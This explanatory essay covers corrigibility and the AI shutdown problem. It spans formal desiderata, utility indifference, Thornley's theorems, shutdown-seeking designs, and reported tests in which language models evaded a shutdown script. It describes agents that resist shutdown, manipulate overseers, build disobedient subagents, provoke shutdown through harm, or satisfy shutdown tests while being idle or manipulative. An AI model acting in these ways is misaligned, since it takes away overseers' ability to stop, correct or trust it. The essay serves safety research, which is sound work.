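# Agents that satisfy formal definitions of corrigibility without being safe or useful

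## What a definition of corrigibility is meant to rule out

Corrigibility is the disposition of an AI system to accept and assist correction, including shutdown, by the people legitimately responsible for it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the notion to the technical literature in a workshop paper. Most of them worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the long-term risks of AI. Researchers have since proposed several formal definitions, because a formula can go into a proof or a training objective and an intuition can't. Some of those formulas admit agents that nobody would want to run, including one that does nothing at all. ("Agent" here has its usual technical sense: a system that chooses actions in pursuit of some goal.)

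### Why an agent might resist shutdown

Definitions of corrigibility are meant to rule out agents that resist shutdown, and an agent can have a reason to resist even if it doesn't fear death. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the example of a highly competent chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Suppose the bot gets another 60 minutes of conversation if it keeps running and none if the user shuts it down, and the probability of shutdown is one half. If the bot doesn't try to influence the user's decision, it gets 30 minutes on average. Steering the conversation away from stopping might make it duller and lose 10 minutes, but if this keeps the user from ever shutting the bot down, the bot gets 50 minutes.

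More generally, suppose that continuing to run is worth V to the agent, that the chance of shutdown is p, and that preventing shutdown reduces the agent's utility by c. The agent does better by preventing shutdown whenever V − c > (1 − p)V, or equivalently c < pV. Survival matters here only as a means to V, and almost any goal could supply V.

The same reasoning applies to changes of goal. Arbital's *Corrigibility*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an agent that collects stamps. If its goal were changed to collecting bottle caps, the future would contain fewer stamps, so the change is a loss by the agent's current goal. This remains true even if the agent learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal. Soares and colleagues point out that it still ranks outcomes by the goal it has, and now has a reason to hide the mismatch.

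*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a formal counting argument about how general the incentive to avoid shutdown is. In the argument, an agent can move into a room on its left, a room on its right, or a state in which it stays off forever. The off state leads nowhere else, while the rooms leave options open, so "most" ways of assigning rewards to states make one of the rooms a better choice than switching off.

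A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley leads to a similar conclusion by a different argument. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates the theorem for an agent that meets six conditions on its preferences and choices, one of which is that it does not care about button-tampering as such. If the agent prefers what it expects with the shutdown button unpressed, it will reliably prevent the button from being pressed. If it prefers what it expects with the button pressed, it will press the button itself. People tend to remember the first case, but the second also causes problems for definitions of corrigibility.

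Thorstad is not persuaded that arguments like these make an agent likely to resist shutdown when it is about to cause a catastrophe. An agent may have many goals, including respect for human wishes, and an action that serves one goal may not serve them as a whole. An agent that learns that people urgently want it off should also treat this as evidence that continuing will end badly, and may then prefer to stop. In tests from 2025, some language models did get around a shutdown script in the middle of a task, though clearer instructions mostly removed the behaviour.

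I think Thorstad is right that these inferences from "useful for most goals" to "likely in practice" are too quick, but his criticism doesn't undermine the case for a definition. On his account, whether an agent resists depends on what it values and how heavily, and its builders may not know that in advance. They still need to specify what behaviour would be acceptable and have a way to check for it.

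### The four conditions of 2015

Soares and colleagues gave such a statement in words. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and it meets at least four conditions:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
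4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or stop the system as the system changes itself or builds new agents. Any agent it creates must therefore be corrigible as well.

The conditions are looser than they look because "tolerates or assists" covers two quite different kinds of agent. Arbital distinguishes a weaker form of corrigibility, in which the agent doesn't interfere, from a stronger form, in which it cooperates, to the point of rebuilding a shutdown button that someone has destroyed. Arbital leaves the stronger form out of its main specification because people might not want an AI to take an active part in its own shutdown.

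The second condition has a different problem because it forbids *attempts*. Carey and Everitt observe that formalising it directly would probably require a theory of intention. They define their own variant by the agent's behaviour and its results, which an outsider can test without inspecting the agent's internals. However, their variant doesn't rule out some kinds of manipulation that the 2015 wording forbids.

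How an agent comes to meet the conditions also matters. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to resist, rather than one that has the incentive but faces obstacles. If an agent is penalized for deception but would still gain from its programmers' false beliefs, it has reason to look for a way to produce those beliefs that the penalty's definition of "deception" doesn't cover. They argue that even if the search fails, the programmers have built a machine that searches for ways to harm them.

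They also thought that making the agent uncertain about its goal was not enough. Their example is an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction. Its programmers assume they can correct it by voicing dissatisfaction, but the agent is trying to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It treats complaints as evidence about which drug to use, and still resists anyone who wants to switch it off to stop the drugging.

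The full notion was too vague to prove anything about, so they turned to the *shutdown problem*, which is roughly how to design an agent that shuts down when told to, does not improperly influence whether anyone tells it to, and otherwise does its job. Shutdown is a crude form of correction, but it raises the same difficulties on a smaller scale. They wrote five formal desiderata for this problem, and later work still starts from them. Nayebi (2026) restates them as the definition of corrigibility, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) uses a version of the list to assess its own method.

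### A model with one request

Checking a definition against a particular agent requires a model that can represent both. Carey and Everitt's model has five parts that occur in order, and each can influence the later ones.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | the agent's first action | the bot shapes the conversation, honestly or otherwise |
| H | the overseer's request; H = 0 means "shut down" | the user asks to stop, or doesn't |
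| D2 | the agent's second action | the bot complies, or opens a new chat window |
| S | the shutdown event; S = 0 means off | the bot, with any helpers it has started, is off or still running |
| U | the human's utility | how good or bad the result is for the user |

The *overseer* is the human who may tell the agent to shut down. The agent controls only D1 and D2, but D1 may affect what the overseer sees and therefore what the overseer asks for.

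The decision to comply (D2) is separate from the shutdown itself (S) because either can happen without the other. An agent can sincerely comply at D2 and still fail to stop, because at D1 it started a helper program that ignores shutdown commands. If the overseer pulls the plug, S = 0 whatever the agent decides. In Carey and Everitt's model, U measures how things go for the *human*, whereas Soares and colleagues used the letter for the agent's utility function. The agent in Carey and Everitt's model may be pursuing something else, such as minutes of conversation.

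A single request is a simplification. Carey and Everitt treat it as a snapshot of a longer process, where D2 is the agent's decision at any chosen moment when it could shut down and D1 is everything it did before then.

A *policy*, written π, is a complete rule for the agent's behaviour. It specifies the action at D1 and the action at D2 for everything the agent might have observed by then, including the request. The policy, the overseer's habits and the chances in the environment together determine the probability of each outcome. The *expected utility* of the policy, E^π[U], is the average of U over the outcomes, weighted by probability.

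We can compare three policies in a small case. The user welcomes the conversation with probability 1/2. If the bot keeps running, U is +1 when the conversation is welcome and −3 when it isn't. If the bot shuts down, U is 0, the neutral level. A user whom the bot has not manipulated asks it to stop exactly when the conversation is unwelcome.

- **Respect and obey.** The bot does not manipulate the user at D1 and follows the request at D2. Half the time it runs and is welcome, and half the time it stops: 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2.
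- **Never stop.** The bot runs whatever the user asks: 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−3) = −1.
- **Always stop.** The bot shuts down whatever the user asks, and the expected utility is 0.

The payoffs are invented for illustration, though the first policy scores 1/2, as it does in Carey and Everitt's version of the example. A definition of corrigibility is meant to rule out the second policy. The third never disobeys a shutdown request, but the user gains nothing from having the bot.

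### Counterexamples and degenerate agents

A counterexample to a definition is a case that the definition classifies wrongly. The definition is too weak if an agent can satisfy it without having the intended property, and too strong if an agent can have the property without satisfying it. For example, a definition that requires shutdown to follow every request with certainty is too strong if it excludes a thoroughly cooperative machine whose power relay sticks once in a billion presses. Builders who use a definition that is too strong will reject some good designs, but with one that is too weak they may accept an unsafe agent as safe.

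The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes definitions with no actual counterexamples from those with no *possible* ones. The stricter standard makes more sense for corrigibility, because the definitions are supposed to hold for machines that nobody has built yet.

Not every mismatch is a defect, though. Philosophers use the word *explication* for a definition that keeps the important uses of a term and stipulates the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the ordered pair in set theory, whose standard definition has odd consequences that mathematicians accept because it gives them the one thing they need from pairs. Formal definitions of corrigibility are explications too, so an odd agent that satisfies one of them is an objection only if it defeats the definition's purpose. People disagree about what that purpose is. An idle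 machine is an acceptable instance if the definition is only supposed to guarantee that the agent won't fight its overseer, but it is a counterexample if the definition is supposed to describe an agent worth building.

A *degenerate agent* is one that meets the letter of a formal definition but lacks the safety or usefulness the definition was meant to secure. Four kinds keep turning up:

- One agent does nothing, so it has nothing to protect from interruption and nothing to offer.
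- Another seeks its own shutdown, and may do deliberate damage to provoke its overseer into pressing the button.
- Another makes correction unnecessary, either by becoming so indispensable that shutdown would hurt more than letting it run, or by stopping at the right moments on its own judgement while ignoring what the overseer says.
- The last obeys harmful instructions as readily as good ones.

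Small changes of wording can decide whether such an agent satisfies a definition. An idle machine tolerates shutdown, deceives nobody and builds no successors, but it fails the third condition in "Corrigibility" (2015) because it neither repairs nor reports a broken shutdown button. The same machine passes Arbital's weaker form, which drops the duty to repair.

These agents matter because people rely on definitions of corrigibility in proofs and tests. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a safety layer meant to add corrigibility to utility-maximising agents, however advanced, and proves that the layer works as intended in a large set of "non-hostile universes". Even a correct proof of this sort may establish only the formal properties that the theorem uses to represent corrigibility. If an unsafe or useless agent also has those properties, the proof alone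 gives no reason to think that the agent with the safety layer is any better. Tests have the same limit, since a model that never starts its task will get a perfect score on a test that counts disobeyed shutdown requests.

A further danger arises when someone trains or optimises a system to satisfy a definition. Soares and colleagues recall an experiment from 2002 in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution met the specification by using the tracks on its circuit board as a radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby computers. A search for corrigible agents may likewise produce an idle one, particularly if idle agents are easier to find than agents that work hard and still let people stop them.

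## Agents that do nothing or seek their own shutdown

On one common view, corrigibility is a short list of conditions about shutdown, and competence is a separate requirement. An idle agent that meets the shutdown conditions then doesn't show that they are flawed, because they aren't meant to ensure that the agent does any work.

### The five desiderata

Soares and colleagues built their formal list for the shutdown problem this way. Their agent maximises the expected value of a utility function that its programmers assemble from two others. The normal function, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down their own goals, and it may contain mistakes. The shutdown function, U_S, rewards the agent for shutting down. The programmers have to combine the two so that the result meets five desiderata:

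1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

An agent could be designed to score 1 if it never acts and 0 otherwise. If doing nothing counts as being off, this agent has an incentive to be off after the button is pressed. It also won't guard the button, press it or build a successor, because each of these is an action. It therefore meets the first four desiderata and fails only the requirement to maximise U_N, provided that U_N ranks some activity above doing nothing.

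This works only if the agent *prefers* idleness. If its utility function scored every outcome the same, it would have no incentive to shut down after the shutdown button is pressed, or to avoid doing damage.

An agent that seeks shutdown turns off when the button is pressed and never stops anyone from pressing it, but it violates the requirement not to cause the button to be pressed. It usually falls short on U_N as well, because it puts effort into getting switched off instead of into its work. However, an agent that does harm because U_N contains a mistake violates none of the five requirements as long as it lets people stop it.

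### When shutdown pays too much or too little

Programmers can produce a shutdown-seeker by accident. The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to use U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose one version of U_S assigns 8 to shutting down after a press and 0 to carrying on, while another assigns 12 and 0. On their own, the two versions express the same preference, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change what the agent would choose. But when U_S is combined with U_N, the size of these values determines whether the agent prefers that the button be pressed.

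In an invented example, normal operation is worth 10 to the agent, and people press the button with probability 1/2 if the agent leaves them alone. The agent can guard the button, which lowers the probability of a press to 1/10 but interferes with its work, reducing the value of normal operation to 9.5. It can also provoke people into pressing the button, which raises the probability to 9/10 but reduces the value of normal operation to 7.

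| Payoff for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Guard it | Provoke a press | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.0 | 9.35 | 7.9 | guard |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.55 | 9.7 | leave alone |
| 12 | 11.0 | 9.75 | 11.5 | provoke |

With a shutdown payoff of 8, for example, leaving the button alone has an expected payoff of 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 8 = 9, and guarding it has an expected payoff of 9/10 × 9.5 + 1/10 × 8 = 9.35. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that the agent will take any manipulative action that lowers its utility under U_N, provided the shutdown payoff is low enough if the action makes a press less likely, or high enough if it makes a press more likely.

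The two errors aren't equally dangerous in this example. An agent with a payoff of 8 will give up at most about 0.9 out of 10 of its normal work to guard the button, while one with a payoff of 12 will give up as much as 8 to provoke a press. The ruined work only counts against the second agent if nobody presses the button, which it has made unlikely. A shutdown-seeker therefore has little reason to protect whatever its programmers asked it to look after. Soares and colleagues warn that if such an agent can't reach the button itself, it might deliberately cause harm to convince its programmers to press it.

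A payoff of exactly 10 removes both incentives. It can be slightly off if the agent would lose more by interfering with the button than it would gain, so this agent would still leave the button alone at 9.5. But a fixed payoff works only while the agent's prospects stay the same. If the agent wins a lottery and can now expect 50 from normal operation, a payoff of 10 is far too low and the agent will try to prevent shutdown. If its prospects fall to 3, the same payoff gives it a reason to seek shutdown.

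### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, had proposed utility indifference, a technique that uses a payoff that changes with how well the agent expects to do. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as a switch between two utility functions that the AI has no incentive to block or trigger, but does have an incentive to keep in working order, even if it can rewrite itself.

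In the version that Soares and colleagues examine, the agent takes a first action a, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and then acts again. If nobody has pressed, it receives U_N. If somebody has, it receives U_S + f(a), where

f(a) = E[U_N, given no press, after a] − E[U_S, given a press, after a].

The first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected from normal operation, so it loses nothing if the button is pressed. The second term subtracts the utility it expects from U_S, so it gains nothing either. If the agent expects 8 from shutdown and 10 from normal operation, the correction is +2. If it expects 12 from shutdown instead, the correction is −2. After the lottery win, it expects 50 from normal operation, so a shutdown utility of 8 gets a correction of +42. In each case, the agent expects the same total utility whether or not the button is pressed.

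The correction depends only on the first action, so after a press the agent still maximises U_S and shuts down. Before a press, it won't give up any U_N merely to change the probability of one. Soares and colleagues prove that it chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it were certain that nobody would press the button. The construction therefore seems to avoid both the guard and the shutdown-seeker while producing an agent that still does its work.

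That same result causes the failures they report. An agent that works as if nobody will ever press the button has no reason to prepare for a press. In their example, an agent running a construction project has to write the control software for the heavy machinery. Suppose the project is worth 9.9 by U_N if the software halts the machines on command, and 10 if it ignores the command. If someone presses the button, U_S gives 0 when the machines halt and −1,000 when they don't. With the obedient software, the correction is 9.9, and the agent expects 9.9 whether or not there is a press. With the disobedient software, the correction is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, which cancels the penalty, and the agent expects 10. It therefore chooses the disobedient software for a gain of 0.1. It would make the same choice however small the gain or large the penalty, so it fails the desideratum about subagents completely.

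The other failure is that the indifferent agent seeks shutdown again under some conditions. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so normal operation, *given no press*, is worth 10. The correction makes the branch with a press worth 10 as well, so the agent expects 10 with the arm and builds it.

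The coin is as likely to land tails as before, and the agent has only arranged to be off when it does. Critics of evidential decision theory (the view that one should pick the action that would be the best news) call this "managing the news". It works for outcomes of any probability, so the agent may take wild gambles and have itself switched off in all but the best case. If it can't reach the shutdown button, it may commit itself to destructive acts after every disappointment so that people will press the button. Conversely, if its programmers tend to switch it off when it receives what it considers very good news, it has a reason to change the programmers.

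Soares and colleagues thought that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix the news management. They were less hopeful about fixing the disobedient machinery, since utility indifference works only because it compensates the agent for whatever it loses through shutdown. The requirements in the list can also conflict, because an agent that must preserve its ability to shut down and otherwise maximise U_N needs a rule for how much U_N to give up for that ability. If it had to preserve the ability no matter how much U_N it lost, it would use up its resources checking over and over that it could still shut down, and would not be much more useful than the idle machine.

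*Corrigibility* takes "shut down" for granted in its formalism but acknowledges that the term is hard to define. An agent that is halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it let go of the machinery at once, but if it has to dismantle everything it started, parts of the agent will keep running for days. An idle agent avoids this problem because it never started anything, which is part of why it fits formal definitions so well. The paper ends without a utility function that meets all five of its desiderata.

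### Three conditions and a theorem

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, uses a shorter list of requirements. The agent must shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, must not try to prevent or cause a press, and must otherwise pursue goals competently. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses nearly the same three conditions, also listing competence separately. Neither list includes the clause about subagents. Thornley notes that his notion is narrower than the 2015 notion of corrigibility, which also covers repairing the button and letting people modify the agent.

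He asks for both competence and willingness to shut down for a practical reason. If researchers can only offer useless agents that are safe to switch off, developers may choose to build useful agents that aren't. An idle agent satisfies the shutdown conditions, but nobody has a reason to use it instead of a dangerous one.

Thornley's first theorem, the one that Thorstad restates, is about a state in which the agent can do one of three things. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Say that the probability of a press is 0.5 if it leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. The choice affects only these probabilities and has no influence on what happens after a press or without one. The agent compares *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over whole courses of events, and it meets six conditions:

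- Its preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is on offer (Option Set Independence).
- It predicts what it would choose at the next step and uses the prediction to assess what it can do now (Backward Induction).
- It is indifferent between courses of events that differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button (Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation).
- Shifting probability between two parts of a lottery that it regards as equally good makes no difference to it (Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries).
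- If it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z (Transitivity).
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a larger chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a smaller one (Better Chances).

Such an agent will reliably try to bring about whichever it prefers, a press or no press.

In outline, the proof compares three options. By Backward Induction, the agent treats trying to prevent a press as a 90% chance of continuing to run and a 10% chance of stopping. Leaving the button alone gives an even chance of each, and trying to cause a press gives a 10% chance of continuing to run. Better Chances then ranks trying to prevent a press highest if the agent prefers to keep running, and reverses the order if it prefers to stop. The attempt itself doesn't affect the ranking because the agent doesn't care about tampering as such.

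In this setting, a preference of any strength is enough for the argument to hold. An agent that values running on at 10 and stopping at 9.99 prevents the button from being pressed as reliably as one that values them at 10 and 0. Unlike the 2015 results, the theorem doesn't require the agent to maximise expected utility. It does assume that the agent gives up nothing by tampering with the button, but Thornley has another theorem for cases where it does give something up. An agent with even a little patience will sometimes accept a worse result now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice.

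An agent with no preference between running and stopping falls outside the theorem, and the easiest way to lack that preference is to have no preferences at all. Thornley's second theorem shows how hard it is for a useful agent to lack it. For example, an agent might discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer, at least among lives of the same length. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short life and 3 in a long one, then because it prefers 4 facts in a long life to 3 in a long life, it must also prefer 4 in a long life to 3 in a short one. By the same reasoning, each short life can tie with at most one long life. The agent can therefore lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs, and in the other 30 or more it has some reason to want the button pressed or unpressed.

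This argument assumes Completeness, which means that the agent never finds two options incomparable. Thornley thinks that training agents to violate Completeness may be a way to avoid the argument's conclusion. Later experiments on such agents use separate scores for their usefulness and their neutrality about when they stop. He finds violating the argument's other assumptions less promising. An agent that violated Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead, so it would be nearly useless. Armstrong's utility indifference violates Option Set Independence, but it has the failures reported in 2015.

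Thorstad thinks that an agent which respects people would escape the theorem by violating a different condition, the one about button manipulation. On his reading, the theorem describes what an agent wants before anyone makes a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than not eat it, but drops it when he tells it to. Similarly, once someone has requested shutdown, an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent between heeding the request and thwarting it. Thornley had considered training agents to dislike tampering, but he doubts that anyone could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough, given how little engineers can predict or explain about what training produces.

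Thornley agrees that we can be no more confident that an agent won't tamper than we are that it violates at least one of the conditions. They disagree about how hard it is to make an agent violate a condition while staying safe, and the theorem doesn't show how hard this is.

### The case for agents that want to be off

If a useful agent will probably want its shutdown button either pressed or left unpressed, its designers can choose which. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building agents whose only final goal is to be shut down, deliberately choosing a kind of agent that the 2015 list excludes.

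An agent that seeks its own shutdown would press its off switch as soon as it could. To get work out of it, people put barriers between the agent and shutdown and remove them once it has finished its tasks. They can also choose barriers that the agent could bypass only with an ability they fear. If they worry about hacking, for example, they can lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens with cryptographic codes and offer the agent access in exchange for work. The agent then has to work for its shutdown unless it learns to hack, in which case it opens the safe and switches itself off.

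Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits for this design. One is that the goal is comparatively easy to specify. Nobody knows how to write down human flourishing as a reward, but a programmer can define shutdown as computing use below some threshold, or reward an agent in training whenever it presses a shutdown button. The same goal works for any task, because the barriers to shutdown determine what the agent has to do. They think it would be considerably harder to train an agent to balance two goals exactly, as utility indifference requires.

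They also expect such an agent to avoid some of the dangerous behaviour that other goals encourage. An agent that only has to make a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has made them. After making a million, it may be 99.999% sure, but it still has a reason to count again or make more, and to take resources from people to do so. An agent that has shut down can't do anything further to make sure. A shutdown-seeking agent is also unlikely to believe falsely that it has succeeded, because if it is still thinking, it can conclude that it isn't off.

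They seem to value shutdown-seekers most as tripwires. People often can't watch for every dangerous ability in a system they have released. If a shutdown-seeker acquires one of the abilities its barriers test for, it shuts itself down, and its operators learn from the shutdown what it had become able to do.

The 2015 objection was that a shutdown-seeking agent will manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson separate this into two complaints. The manipulation might hurt people, which would make the agent unsafe, or people might give in and switch it off all the time, so that it wouldn't be useful.

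Goldstein and Robinson reply that both complaints describe badly designed barriers, and that a shutdown-seeking design lets people fail safely and try again. Suppose users want cute pictures of animals and the agent produces disturbing ones to get itself switched off. The users can switch it off and change the next version so that misbehaviour is a poor route to shutdown. One way is a "slow shutdown", which cuts the agent's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone but doesn't quite turn it off. The agent would then do better to draw the cute pictures. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the objection would be decisive only if someone showed that effective barriers are impossible.

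This works for disturbing pictures because seeing a few does people little harm. An agent with access to something vital can make a threat that, if carried out, would leave people no chance to build a second version, and the payoff table above suggests that the agent would have little to lose by carrying it out. The slow shutdown also requires operators to be able to cut the agent's computing power before it acts. If they already have that much control, the shutdown goal adds little. So the reply works for agents that are weak or well contained, but the original objection was least worrying for those agents. Goldstein and Robinson partly allow for this. They are open to the possibility that no barrier would hold a superintelligent agent, and they suggest, as one option, using shutdown-seekers only during development and testing and giving the deployed version a different goal.

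Goldstein and Robinson mention other ways the design could go wrong. Training may produce an agent that cares about pressing the button instead of shutting down, and it would then disable the button so that it could keep pressing it without being turned off. An agent that believes it is identical with all its copies might try to destroy the whole world to make sure every part of itself is off. A shutdown-seeker might also build helpers that don't want to shut down, if they would get the work done sooner. Goldstein and Robinson answer that the agent would want safe helpers for the same reasons people do. That seems right only until the agent shuts down, because an agent whose only goal is to be off has no reason to care what its helpers do afterwards.

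"Shutdown-Seeking AI" describes its proposal as an approach to safety that doesn't require corrigibility. A shutdown-seeker lets people turn it off but may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because losing that goal would make it less likely to shut down. It therefore satisfies half of the first condition in the 2015 paper "Corrigibility", which asks the agent to tolerate attempts both to alter it and to turn it off.

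Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown for a different reason. He doesn't assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. An agent that discovered a disastrous fault in itself and asked its operators to switch it off would violate Thornley's conditions, so the ban is too strong in this respect.

Dropping it creates a problem, though. Thorstad's version keeps only the demands that the agent shut down on request, not try to prevent requests, and otherwise pursue goals competently. The competence clause then has to exclude every shutdown-seeker by itself, but it doesn't specify whose goals the agent should pursue. An agent whose only goal is to be off may be pursuing that goal very competently when it wrecks a laboratory to get itself shut down. The matching clause in the 2015 list refers to U_N, the function that the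 programmers wrote, so it excludes this agent. A narrower ban on provoking shutdown through damage or deceit would allow the honest request, but the word "deceit" would bring back the difficulty of defining manipulation.

### What shutdown tests on language models count

In the best-known shutdown test on language models, which Thorstad describes in detail, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to solve. The models ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, they received a message that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems.

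The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown requests lowered the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted 67% of the time. When they told it that the instruction took priority over all others, it resisted 2% of the time.

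Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour. The models had two conflicting orders and no clear instructions on which came first or how to shut down. Thorstad reports that when the two researchers told three leading models to comply by continuing to run the command, the resistance disappeared entirely. It did not return when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. The original result is therefore weak evidence for any drive to survive, though the models did put an unfinished task ahead of a shutdown warning until someone told them which came first.

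A newer experiment, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), deals with part of the ambiguity by letting a model check who sent the request. It took recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks, cut them off at ten points, and inserted one of six shutdown requests. The model under test could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask to verify the sender's signature. The experiment tested seven models in 63,000 trials, using 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% on recorded conversations with real developers. The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Without the signature check, that model's rate on the same tasks was 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23.0%.

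All these figures measure only whether a model stops. Under the scoring rules of Biyani and colleagues, a program that answered every message with the command to terminate would have a non-compliance rate of zero. A program that returned only blank replies would too, because the rules record a blank reply as "no decision" and count only postponements, refusals and continued work as failures. The model also doesn't need to have done the earlier part of the task. In the trials with developers' conversations, all seven models took over the same recorded sessions.

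A program that always terminates would fail an additional test by Biyani and colleagues, who hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during their tasks. The right response was to carry on. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Grok 4.6 in 15, and Qwen 3.8 27B in none. Gemini and Grok had been among the more compliant models with genuine requests, and Qwen had been the least compliant overall. Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would score as fully compliant.

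## Measuring usefulness separately from willingness to be shut down

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) give each agent two scores, one for how evenly it spreads its choices over shorter and longer running times, and one for usefulness, meaning how well it uses the running time it gets. An agent has to do well on both, so it can't succeed merely by stopping.

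### Preferences between runs of equal length

The scores are part of Thornley's plan for getting around his own theorems about the shutdown button. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. Such an agent prefers a two-hour run in which it discovers four facts to one in which it discovers three. It has no preference between a two-hour run and a five-hour run, whatever happens in either.

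"Preference" here refers to behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X from the pair, and it lacks a preference if it would choose at random. Lacking a preference is different from rating the two equally. Someone who rates tea and coffee equally will choose the coffee if it comes with a biscuit, but Thornley's agent still chooses at random between a short run and a long run after the long run has improved. This violates Completeness, so his second theorem no longer applies.

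Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent trained this way would not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. A deployed agent seldom chooses its running time directly. It chooses between gambles over running times, and resisting shutdown usually takes some effort or time. They compare an agent that makes this effort to a person who agrees to settle a matter by tossing a coin and then pays to have the coin biased, when they could have picked a side for free. They expect training to remove this behavior from capable agents, so that they never spend effort or time to shift the odds between running times.

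The argument assumes that an agent always has to give something up to resist shutdown. More exactly, for every way of resisting, there must be a way of allowing shutdown that could lead to the same running times, gives a result at least as good for each running time, and gives a better result for at least one. The argument doesn't cover an agent that can delay its shutdown without giving anything up. Thornley and colleagues themselves call the reasoning somewhat speculative.

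### The two scores

Let L be the running time that a policy π happens to produce and C the value of the coins it collects, coins being a stand-in for whatever work the agent is supposed to do. The *Neutrality score* is the Shannon entropy of the running time, a standard measure of how unpredictable a random quantity is:

Neutrality(π) = − Σ P(L = l) · log₂ P(L = l)

The *Usefulness score* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it got:

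Usefulness(π) = Σ P(L = l) · E[C | L = l] / max E[C | L = l]

Both sums are over the possible run lengths l, and the maximum is the best any policy could achieve in a run of that length. In the experiments, coins collected later count for slightly less.

Suppose an agent runs for 2 steps unless it presses a button that extends the run to 5. It can collect at most 1 coin in a short run and at most N in a long one.

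| Policy | Neutrality | Usefulness | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random length, collects nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always short, collects the best | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always long, collects the best | 0 | 1 | N |
| Even mixture, collects the best | 1 | 1 | (1 + N)/2 |

For the even mixture, Neutrality is −(½ · log₂ ½ + ½ · log₂ ½) = 1, the maximum for two running times, and Usefulness is ½ · 1/1 + ½ · N/N = 1.

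The policy that collects nothing is a version of the idle agent. It doesn't favor a longer run, so its Neutrality score is the same as a good agent's, but its Usefulness is 0. The two fixed-length policies waste nothing, so they score full Usefulness and do badly only on Neutrality. Designers would clearly object to an agent that always extends its run. Thornley and colleagues also want to exclude the one that always stops early, because a more capable agent with that preference might accept a loss to hasten its own shutdown, for example by behaving badly on purpose.

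### A reward that produces both

To train agents towards the even mixture, they use a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. It works as follows:

1. The agent plays the same small environment many times in a row, and nothing it observes tells it which run it is in or what it did in earlier ones.
2. For a coin of value c, it earns a preliminary reward of c/m, where m is the largest total it could have collected in a run of the length it chose. A perfect short run and a perfect long run therefore both earn 1.
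3. The training program multiplies this by λ^(n − (i − 1)/k). Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, i is the number of the current run, n is how many earlier runs had the same length, and k is how many lengths are possible.

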